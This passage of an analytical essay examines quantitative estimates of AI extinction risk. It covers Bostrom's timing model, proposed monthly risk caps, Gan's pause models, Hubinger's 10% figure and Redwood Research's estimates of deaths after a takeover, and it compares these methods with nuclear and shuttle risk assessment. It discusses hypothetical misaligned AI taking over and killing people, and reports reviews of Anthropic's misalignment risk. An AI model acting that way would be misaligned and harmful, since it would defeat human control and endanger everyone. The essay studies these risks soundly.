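Bostrom says the models don't support any particular policy by themselves. A real pause could come too early, push development into military programmes or less careful countries, become permanent, or end in the kind of sudden jump Kokotajlo warned of.

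### Objections to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation counts only people alive today, even though Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade others that future generations matter. Häggström thinks Bostrom can disown the conclusion by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies, while policymakers may still act on it. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse that moral view all things considered, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view and is worth analysing separately.

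Another critic in that discussion argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for tiny chances of immortality, and added that people alive today do care about what happens after they die. Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they serve their current citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He is probably right, but people can care less about future generations than about themselves and still object to extinction. Even a modest concern for the future would favour a longer wait, since waiting in the example above reduces people's expected lifespan by 15% but lowers extinction risk by nearly eight percentage points.

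Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures people's wellbeing and mostly ignores what they want. He doubts that many people would accept a large risk of being killed by AI for a chance of living to 1,000, and he thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. In the online discussion, Bostrom said that a surgeon can explain the odds and still leave the decision to the patient. The analogy is weaker for a whole population, because a launch also imposes the risk on everyone who would refuse it.

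Bostrom also assumes in this model that superintelligence is the main hope of a much longer life. He then considers what would happen if ordinary medicine had cut the death rate just as sharply by the time AGI existed. If AGI were available now and carried a 50% risk, this would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a lower discount rate. He doesn't estimate how likely such a medical breakthrough is, so his main tables don't show how long someone who expects one should wait.

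### A cap on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) considers several possible rules for AI companies. One is a pause. Others would set minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, or let companies use only models at least nine months old to automate AI research. The group would prefer to limit hazard directly, if regulators could make that work, by capping the existential risk each company may create per month, as judged by independent assessors.

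Its worked example covers the takeoff from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, the takeoff takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Risk limits cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group says this works out to roughly 1% per company per month with three leading companies.

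The arithmetic is right if the takeoff still lasts 18 months. Three companies then create 54 company-months of risk. If each company-month carries a 1% risk, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99⁵⁴, or 58%, so the total risk is 42%. The full-speed risk of 75% corresponds to about 2.5% per company per month.

But the limits are meant to slow the companies down. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted. If the American companies used that whole year, the takeoff would last 30 months, and a monthly risk of 1% per company would bring the total risk to 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require an average monthly risk of about 0.57% per company. A monthly cap therefore limits the total only if something also limits the number of months and the number of companies.

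The AI Futures Project presents these numbers as an example and says it is highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. It also expects the risk to be concentrated late in the takeoff, so the maximum for any one month would have to be higher than the average. Its main argument for limiting risk directly is that a fixed limit on research computing power adds most of its extra time early, when AI is less dangerous and less useful for safety research.

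### When nobody knows how well safety research works

The economist Li Gan built a model around this example in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A company divides its computing power between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which protects every later system. The hazard at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

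F is the AI's capability, h is the state hazard of having a system that capable, and k is the step hazard of each further gain in capability. The step hazard per month is k times the speed of progress. Raising S by 0.69 halves the total hazard.

The model needs a figure for how much protection a month of safety research provides. Nobody has measured this, so Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's example. He treated the example's safety rules as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with the usual 5% of computing power going to safety research, and calculated how productive that research must be to lower the risk from 75% to 40%. He found that each month must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. The model therefore can't be used to confirm that a year's delay would cut the risk to 40%, because Gan assumed that result to get the 8.3%. If research were half as productive and the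 full-speed risk were still 75%, the same pause would leave a risk of about 57%.

Gan then asks whether a regulator can promise both a limit on monthly hazard and a delay of no more than 12 months. The limit is about 1.6% per company per month, or 4.9% for all three. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard 57 times the limit, and bringing it under the limit takes 5.8 halvings. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The 18-month takeoff and the 12-month delay allow 30 months. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep both promises.

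In one plan, the company spends the first year on safety research alone. Because its computing power quadruples during that year, it can then follow the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety. Every milestone arrives exactly a year late. The plan works as long as productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value, and at 69% it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Customers get no service for 30 months, a loss Gan values at 13% of what they would have received over five years.

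In this model the 12-month pause and the safety-first plan lead to the same arrival date, but the risk is 40% with the pause and 8% with the safety-first plan. Most of the benefit comes from how much safety research the company does before and after development resumes. A forecaster who gives one conditional risk for each arrival date averages over such plans, and that average is a poor guide to the effect of any one plan.

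The 8% also depends on the assumptions that the danger ends once AI dominates top human experts, and that knowledge gained from early systems keeps protecting people from much stronger ones. Gan reran the model with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, and the required productivity didn't change. But he lowered the hazard limit in the same proportion, which makes the unchanged result less reassuring.

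The assumed rate of safety progress varies widely between these models. Gan's 8.3% a month compounds to 64% a year. Bostrom assumes 5% or 10% a year before AGI exists, and about Gan's rate only for the first few months afterward. Under Bostrom's basic formula with a starting risk of 75%, the best wait is 3.4 years if progress is 64% a year and 13.2 years if it is 10%. Neither author derived the rate from data on past safety research.

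### Delay with a rival

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the model to two countries. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, fewer ideas spread as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. Even so, when only the leader limits its monthly hazard, its own risk of causing a catastrophe falls but the world's risk rises, because the follower catches up when the AI is already very capable.

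If both countries pause, each needs enough time to respond should the other secretly resume work. The time available shrinks during the pause because both keep acquiring computing power. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. After 18.9 months, the monitoring required to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, this would happen after 31.8 months. The AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China includes a five-year pause.

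Gan states which inputs he assumed and which he fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, and he describes the result as a scenario. The 18.9-month figure also depends on his assumptions about how much each government values winning. The model gives a reason to expect a pause to become harder to maintain as computing power grows, but it can't predict how many months a real pause would last.

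## Public estimates for the next ten years

Public estimates usually give only a total probability, whereas a model states its starting risk as an assumption that anyone can read and change. On 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on social media that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

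The post made P(doom) front-page news. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) listed Hubinger's estimate alongside others, including 10–20% from Hinton and 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Those other figures had no deadline, and Amodei's was for a "catastrophic outcome", which can be much milder than extinction. Hubinger's claim is narrower and easier to analyse because it specifies both the outcome and the period.

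### What the 10% implies

Hubinger didn't say when he expected dangerous AI or how dangerous he thought it would be. Many pairs of arrival chance and conditional risk multiply to 10%. The lag between arrival and catastrophe also matters, because the AI has to arrive and then kill everyone before September 2036. The table spreads the chance of arrival evenly over the ten years. It gives the lowest chance of the AI eventually killing everyone, whether before or after that date, that would bring the ten-year total to 10%.

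| Chance of arrival within ten years | No lag | Three-year lag | Five-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 14% | 20% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 18% | 25% |
| 50% | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| 25% | 40% | 57% | 80% |
| 15% | 67% | 95% | Impossible |

With a five-year lag, only AI that arrives in the first five years can kill everyone by the deadline, so the risk needed to reach 10% doubles. Higher figures also fit, since Hubinger said "more than" 10%. The same post could have been written by someone who is sure the AI will come this decade and gives humanity nearly a 90% chance of surviving it, or by someone who doubts it will come this decade but expects it to kill everyone if it does.

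In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) separates several dates that people confuse, including when AI gains a given ability, when humans can no longer change the outcome, when AI is visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead. Hubinger's claim is about the last. Mowshowitz also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6–12 months. A takeover would not make Hubinger right if people were still alive in 2036.

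### The latest dates

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are one possible source for the chance that transformative AI arrives. In April 2026 it reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave these dates for an automated coder.

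| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

A ten-year estimate depends less on the medians than on how much probability falls after 2036. Kokotajlo left less than 10% for those years. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead gave the automated coder an 80% chance of arriving by January 2035, which leaves at most 20% for after 2036 or never. AI that could kill everyone would presumably come after the automated coder, so both forecasters' probabilities of it arriving by 2036 should be somewhat lower.

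The group moved its dates again in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work, which they call top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), would arrive before 2028.

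If killing everyone takes TED-AI, arrivals before 2028 would be enough to reach Hubinger's 10% with a conditional risk of 29% at the low end of that range or 15% at the high end, and would leave more than eight years for the lag. Including later arrivals would lower the required conditional risk, but never below 10%, because the chance of arrival can't exceed 100%.

This ceiling limits how much even dramatic news about when AI will arrive can change a ten-year estimate of catastrophe. Someone who gave arrival within ten years an 80% chance, and catastrophe a 12.5% chance if it did arrive, would put the total risk at 10%. Becoming certain of arrival would raise that to 12.5%. The total would rise further only if they had substantially lowered their estimate because AI might arrive too close to the deadline for a catastrophe to follow in time, or if they believed that early arrival is more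 dangerous.

The group's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but Hubinger's sentence doesn't include that condition. If TED-AI has a 95% chance of arriving within ten years at full speed, a 30% chance of a slowdown that delays it beyond then lowers the chance of arrival to 66.5% and raises the required conditional risk from 10.5% to 15%.

The biggest reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

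Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people reacted too strongly. Anthropic staff reported in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI researchers' answers to a question about a similar trade-off imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. More importantly here, he objects that evidence about automating AI research doesn't show how soon AI will master everything else. Progress in other fields may need data that AI can't collect quickly. A forecaster who accepts this could expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 but TED-AI much later.

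### "By 2030"

The journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but a few lines later described the quote as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. That shortens the period from ten years to about 4.3, even if "by 2030" includes all of that year.

Shortening the deadline greatly raises the implied chance that powerful AI, if it arrives, kills everyone. For someone who gives arrival an 80% chance, spread evenly over the decade, this conditional risk rises from 12.5% to 29% if there is no lag between arrival and extinction. With a three-year lag, only AI that arrives in the first 1.3 years can kill everyone before the shorter deadline, so the conditional risk rises from 18% to 96%.

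The difference is smaller for someone who accepts the November dates. If TED-AI has a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 and the lag is no more than three years, a conditional risk of 15% gives about a 10% chance of extinction by the end of 2030. But Hubinger didn't give those dates, and his sentence doesn't imply that he accepts them.

The changed deadline also exaggerates Hubinger's disagreement with other forecasts. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters of different sizes. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Human extinction would count as such a disaster, so a 10% chance of it by 2030 is 20 times their upper limit. Hubinger's real claim still clearly disagrees with theirs, but by much less, since it is at least twice their limit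 for 2050, with a deadline 14 years earlier.

### From takeover to extinction

In a 2026 online discussion, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gave a higher estimate for a different event, a chance of about 35% that an AI takeover happens within ten years. That figure already accounts for the chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive in that time. If he thought arrival was 80% likely, his estimate of the chance of takeover within the ten years, given arrival, would be about 44%.

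Shlegeris mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would happen after a takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guessed that a takeover by misaligned AI would have a 25% chance of causing extinction and would kill, on average, about half of the people then alive. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives 8.75%, close to Hubinger's threshold.

But Greenblatt's 25% covers the 300 years after the takeover, so the 8.75% is the chance that a takeover happens within ten years and eventually leads to extinction. The chance of extinction within those ten years can't be higher and may be much lower.

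Greenblatt's reasons suggest how much lower the ten-year risk might be. He attributed 15 percentage points to industrial growth, in which AI systems might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. Killing people for its own sake added four points, and killing them to win or keep power added about four more. If all the industrial deaths came after the ten-year deadline and all the others came before it, the ten-year risk would be about 3%. It could be lower still because some of the takeovers would happen late in the decade.

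The 25% is also very uncertain. Greenblatt thinks that keeping humans alive would take less than a billionth of a powerful AI's eventual resources, so even a slight wish to do so might be enough. He put the chance of such a wish at about 85%, whether it came from the AI's own preferences or from trade with others who care about humans. A reader who followed the same argument couldn't put it above 10–15%. Since Greenblatt expects everyone to die if the AI has no such wish, the reader's figure implies at least an 85% chance of extinction after a takeover. Multiplying that by Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover gives about a 30% chance of extinction, without changing the expected date or the chance of takeover.

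### A conditional claim with no date

Yudkowsky and Soares focus almost entirely on conditional risk in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. The claim includes no timeline. Someone who fully accepts it would put the ten-year risk at 5% if they thought superintelligence had a 5% chance of arriving in time to kill everyone by 2036, and at 90% if they thought that chance was 90%.

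News about arrival dates therefore can't confirm or refute the book's main claim. Greenblatt's argument bears on that claim because it concerns what happens after the AI exists. Even if superintelligence were certain to take over, his figure would leave a 75% chance that some humans survive. He still expects humans to lose control of their future in that case, so he disagrees with the book much more about extinction than about whether a takeover would be a catastrophe.

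In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that the book had helped him organise his thoughts, but that he was still too uncertain to defend a particular view of the risk. He thought the risk was worth working on anyway, because reducing the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That figure is the same whether the starting risk is 2% or 20%.

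### Low risk from today's models

A high risk over ten years is compatible with a low risk now. Anthropic judged that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. Three METR researchers agreed that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

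AI capable of causing a catastrophe doesn't seem to exist yet, so the total risk from current models is low, even if the risk would be high once such AI arrived. If today's models carried a 0.1% risk of catastrophe a year and never improved, the total over a decade would be about 1%. At least nine tenths of a 10% estimate for the same decade would then have to come from systems that nobody has built.

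In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the misalignment risk from deployed models to be very low in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Hubinger was one of the two internal reviewers. METR agreed that the risk was low, partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited abilities. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

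If the risk is judged low because current models are weak, that judgement may no longer hold as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that abilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the catastrophic risk low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research. Reassurance about later models would require evidence that the conditional risk is low, which the October reviewers didn't find in Anthropic's report.

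### The case against giving a number

Some critics think nobody should publish figures like Hubinger's. Shendruk calls them hunches with a percent sign, because there are no past AI extinctions to count, and says that averaging baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. The software engineer Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that when a senior Anthropic researcher says "10%", the public assumes the number is based on expertise and evidence. He wants researchers to explain the dangers without giving a probability. Hinton, whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such an estimate is making a wild guess.

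Harford objects that even an accurate forecast may leave out what people need to know. He describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. The forecast couldn't have saved the business even if it was right. He doubts that exchanging P(doom) figures is a good way to start a conversation about regulating AI or preventing a catastrophe.

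The critics are right that Hubinger's job doesn't make his 10% a measurement, but people who don't give a number are still judging the risk. A government that rejects a costly pause because it thinks extinction is too unlikely has already decided that the risk is below some level, and stating that level lets others challenge it. Gold's own wording, that AI poses "serious risks", could describe a 1% or a 50% chance of extinction. Gowers's calculation justifies cheap precautions in both cases, but the choice between better testing and halting an industry may depend on which figure is closer to the truth.

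Harford's mainframe story is a better argument against giving only a total than against using probabilities in general. The planners needed to forecast which kinds of computer people would buy as well as the total demand. Similarly, with separate figures for arrival, takeover and extinction, a government could see whether it is preparing for something likely but survivable or unlikely but deadly.

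Parts of a timing estimate can be checked against actual progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and AI experts had both expected too little. The scenario in *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure later revised to 75%. Estimates of conditional risk have no comparable track record. Harford suggests that forecasts of smaller AI disasters, which people can observe and survive, might eventually provide some evidence about larger ones.

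## Nuclear reactors: how probabilistic risk assessment separates the same two factors

Nobody can yet check an estimate of the conditional risk from AI against events. Nuclear engineers have made estimates with a similar structure since the 1970s, and enough reactors have since melted down to provide some test of them. The engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how often something goes wrong at a plant and, separately, how likely the plant's defences are to fail when it does.

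Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, describe a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a list of scenarios, each with a probability and an amount of damage. They object to multiplying probability by damage because a likely nuisance and an unlikely disaster can then get the same number.

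### A small worked example

A reactor PRA begins with a list of starting events, such as a pipe break, a fire or a loss of grid power. For each one, analysts draw an event tree, which branches at every safety system according to whether the system works. Some paths end with the reactor safely shut down and others with damage to the core, which holds the fuel. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one safety system to the component failures that could cause it. It joins those failures with AND if all of them must happen and with OR if any one is enough.

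Suppose a plant loses grid power 0.05 times a year, an illustrative rate from *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The other numbers are invented. Two diesel generators should take over, and each has a 2% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.02², or 0.04%. The switchgear that connects them to the plant has a 0.01% chance of failing, which would make both useless, so backup power fails about 0.05% of the time. If backup power fails, there is a 20% chance that nobody restores power before the core overheats.

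The conditional probability of core damage is therefore 0.05% × 20%, or 0.01%. Multiplying by 0.05 gives 0.000005 core-damage accidents a year, or five per million reactor-years. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.) The plant's core-damage frequency adds up all the starting events, where λᵢ is how often event i happens:

Core-damage frequency = Σᵢ λᵢ × P(core damage | event i)

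| Starting event | Times per year | Chance of core damage if it happens | Core damage per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power | 0.05 | 0.01% | 5 |
| Small pipe break | 0.002 | 0.5% | 10 |
| Large pipe break | 0.0001 | 2% | 2 |
| Serious fire | 0.003 | 0.1% | 3 |
| Total | | | 20 |

A large pipe break is four times as likely as a small one to damage the core if it happens, but it is so rare that it contributes only a fifth as much to the total rate of core damage. That total is one accident per 50,000 reactor-years, so the chance of core damage over 40 years of operation is 1 − e^(−40 × 0.00002), or about 0.08%.

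### Where the parallel with AI breaks

The formula has the same form as the one for total AI risk, with the frequency of a starting event in place of the arrival probability and the chance that it leads to core damage in place of conditional risk. Listing starting events separately serves the same purpose as separating arrival dates. A storm that cuts off the grid may also flood the generators, so storms need their own row. An engineer who used one average for all power losses would underestimate the effect of stormier weather, just as a single average conditional risk gave the wrong total when AI's arrival dates moved.

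But a reactor usually returns to normal after a starting event, and the same event can happen again. At the rate above, a fleet of 100 reactors would lose grid power about five times a year, so operators could measure the frequency within a few years. They could also see how well the defences worked, since almost every power loss ends safely. The NRC calculates the conditional probability of core damage for real incidents and uses it to help decide what kind of inspection team to send. Transformative AI arrives only once, so forecasters can't count past arrivals or learn from earlier, harmless ones.

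Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. A reactor's rate of power losses is therefore a frequency, but AI's arrival has only a probability. Kaplan and Garrick thought probability was the right tool for one-time events and was most needed when there is little data. That is a good reason to put a number on AI's arrival, but it doesn't provide a way to check the number.

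### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying 2% by 2% for the generators assumed that one failure doesn't make the other more likely. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives an early example of the same assumption. In 1966 General Electric estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million per year, because it expected each of three major subsystems to fail only once in a hundred years.

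A common-cause failure happens when a single event or flaw, such as a design error, a maintenance mistake or a flood, disables several components. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a NASA workshop presentation (Boyer, 2017), gives an example with two valves that each have a 0.1% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. The simplest correction for common causes uses a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also disable the others like it. With a beta factor of 4.7%, common causes add 47 cases per million in which both valves fail, bringing the total to 48.

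Adding a third valve would cut the independent risk to one in a billion, but the total would stay at about 47 in a million, because the beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables all three. A more detailed model, which allows for causes that disable only two, gives a total of 26 in a million.

Applying the same 4.7% to the two generators raises the chance that backup power fails from 0.05% to 0.144%. Core damage from power losses then rises from 5 to 14.4 events per million reactor-years, and the plant's total rises from 20 to 29.4.

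The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had 13 backup generators. Raju calculates that if each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of 12 failing would be about one in 100 billion. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. The earthquake that caused the tsunami had already cut the plant off from the grid, so the same earthquake caused both the starting event and the backup failure. The formula can represent this only if somebody thinks to give large earthquakes and their tsunamis a separate row.

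### Uncertainty about a shared number

Two components can also be linked by what engineers don't know about them, even if nothing physical connects their failures. George Apostolakis and Stanley Kaplan drew attention to this problem in 1981. Suppose a safety system fails only if two valves of the same model both fail, and engineers think the model's failure probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. Both valves have the same failure probability, whichever it is, so the chance that both fail is the average of 0.1%² and 1.9%², which is 0.0181%. That is almost twice the 0.01% that engineers would get by squaring the mean probability of 1%.

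Writing X for the unknown failure probability,

E[X²] = E[X]² + Var(X)

The variance is the covariance of X with itself, so this is the same correction that applied when averaging over people's views of AI risk.

The correction grows quickly as uncertainty widens. Siu and colleagues give an example in which core-damage frequency has a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve) with a 95th percentile 100 times its 5th. If the valves' failure probability were that uncertain, the mean of its square would be seven times the square of its mean. For three identical valves, multiplying the means would understate the risk by a factor of about 360.

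A simulation that draws a new failure probability for each valve loses this effect entirely, much as Bates's simulation lost the covariance by mixing different people's answers. *Uncertainty analysis of reactor safety systems with statistically correlated failure data* notes that most fault-tree calculations up to then had treated the failure data as uncorrelated. Testing more valves would reduce this kind of dependence, because engineers would learn how reliable valves of that model are, but it wouldn't reduce the dependence caused by a flood that reaches both valves.

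### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear power plants. The study estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or 50 per million, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). WASH-1400 left out numerical estimates for accidents started by earthquakes, or by fires or floods inside the plant.

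In 1977 the NRC commissioned a committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. According to Raju, the review was critical, and the NRC then announced that it did not consider the study's estimates of overall risk reliable.

In March 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident began with a small loss of cooling water, and the operators made it worse because they misunderstood what was happening. Siu and colleagues credit the earlier Reactor Safety Study with showing, against the prevailing view, that small pipe breaks could matter more than the large ones plants were designed to withstand, and that human error was a major source of risk. But Benjamin and colleagues say the core melted mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a factor the study had left out when it estimated the chance that emergency cooling would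 fail.

Critics had already objected that no list of scenarios can be complete. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a category for everything else and estimating its probability like any other. One piece of evidence is that nothing in the category has happened yet, but this is weak evidence early on. If unlisted accidents happened at a rate of 1,000 per million reactor-years, 20 times the study's total, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 500 reactor-years.

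### Counting meltdowns

By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. The observed rate of core damage depends heavily on which accidents and reactors one counts.

| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Per million reactor-years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All power reactors, including early ones | 11 | 14,400 | 764 | Siu and colleagues |
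| Commercial reactors with significant melting of fuel | 8 | 15,247 | 525 | Raju |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 394 | Raju |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 15,000 | 200 | Benjamin and colleagues |
| American light-water reactors only | 1 | 3,840 | 260 | Siu and colleagues |

Siu and colleagues collected PRA estimates, most from 2008 or later, for 61 American reactors. The estimates ranged from about 4 to 100 per million reactor-years and averaged about 50, the same as the Reactor Safety Study's figure.

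Part of the dispute is about how to define core damage. The eight accidents Raju counts include one at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969, in which 50 kilograms of fuel melted. PRAs usually estimate the chance of widespread damage to the core, so it is doubtful whether that accident belongs in the comparison.

Raju counts the three meltdowns at Fukushima separately because the reactor-year total includes all three reactors. That is right for estimating how many cores melt per reactor-year. But the usual statistical tests assume that accidents are independent, and three meltdowns caused by one tsunami provide much less evidence than three unrelated ones.

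These choices can determine whether the record looks surprising. If every reactor in the world had carried a risk of 50 accidents per million reactor-years, the expected number of accidents in 15,247 reactor-years would have been 0.76. The chance of three or more would have been about 4%, and of six or more about 1 in 7,000.

Siu and colleagues object that all such worldwide counts treat reactors as interchangeable. Chernobyl had a very different design from American reactors, and many plants made changes after Three Mile Island. A worldwide count therefore can't refute an estimate for a particular American plant. Counting only American reactors removes part of the problem, but one accident is too few to estimate the rate precisely. Siu and colleagues' 90% range for the American rate is 10 to 800 per million, which includes both the PRA average of 50 and a rate 16 times as high. At the PRA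 average, the chance of at least one American accident by then was 17%.

Raju challenges the much lower figures that manufacturers give for new reactors: 0.7 accidents per million reactor-years for Areva's EPR, 0.5 for Westinghouse's AP1000 and 0.1 for a Russian design built in India. If the world's reactors had been that safe, the expected number of accidents would have been about 0.01 or less. None of the eight accidents involved these designs, so the comparison assumes that new reactors resemble old ones to some degree. Raju finds that the accident record still conflicts with the manufacturers' figures even if safety improved exponentially over time or varied greatly between regions. A new design could still be a sudden improvement, but nobody can confirm a figure as low as 0.7 from experience, because a fleet of 400 such reactors would take about 3,500 years, on average, to have one accident.

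Siu and colleagues also say that PRAs "do not make predictions". They compare a PRA to a calculation that two dice are most likely to add up to seven, which doesn't mean that the next roll will be a seven. This is a fair answer to the complaint that a PRA failed to predict a particular accident. But enough reactor-years can show that a PRA's estimated accident rate is too low, just as enough rolls can show that dice are loaded.

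### The space shuttle

The space shuttle flew 135 times and lost two crews, on Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official Challenger report, that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle had ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% using the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, almost 900 times the 0.025% implied by the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The accident isn't evidence against PRA, because the managers hadn't used that method. NASA officials argued that the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" for a vehicle with a crew, and preferred engineering judgement to numerical probabilities.

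The PRAs of the 1990s are a better test. One from 1995 put the risk at 1 in 145 per flight, as The New York Times reported, and a 1998 analysis put it at 1 in 234. After three decades of flights, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the programme's latest risk model to calculate the risk at earlier dates, undoing the design changes one by one. The result was 1 in 12 for the first flight and about 1 in 10 for some later flights before Challenger. Even at its safest, the shuttle had a risk of 1 in 90, so the 1998 estimate was too low by a factor of at least 2.6.

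Hamlin's figures also come from a model, and the people who built it knew about both accidents. The number of losses alone is much weaker evidence, because a constant risk of 1 in 145 per flight would have given a 24% chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights.

In an interview quoted by collectSPACE, shuttle programme manager John Shannon said of the early risk that "there was no way to know at the time". Engineers may not have been able to foresee how each shuttle would be lost, but they had evidence that the overall risk was high. Feynman describes a safety officer who had counted past rocket launches and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed. For mature solid-fuel rockets, Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable. The shuttle used two such rockets, so these alone would have made its risk about 1 in 25. He thought special care might bring the risk for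 each rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not as low as 1 in 1,000.

### Accurate parts and missing scenarios

The clearest evidence that PRA is well calibrated comes from components and safety systems. Siu and colleagues report that the component failure rates used in PRAs generally agree with operating experience, which is unsurprising because many of the rates come from that experience. Comparing the calculated reliability of whole safety systems with the operating record is a harder test. The two agreed reasonably well for four of the five types of system that researchers compared, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. Early analysts relied on expert judgement to estimate how often starting events occur, and their estimates were too high.

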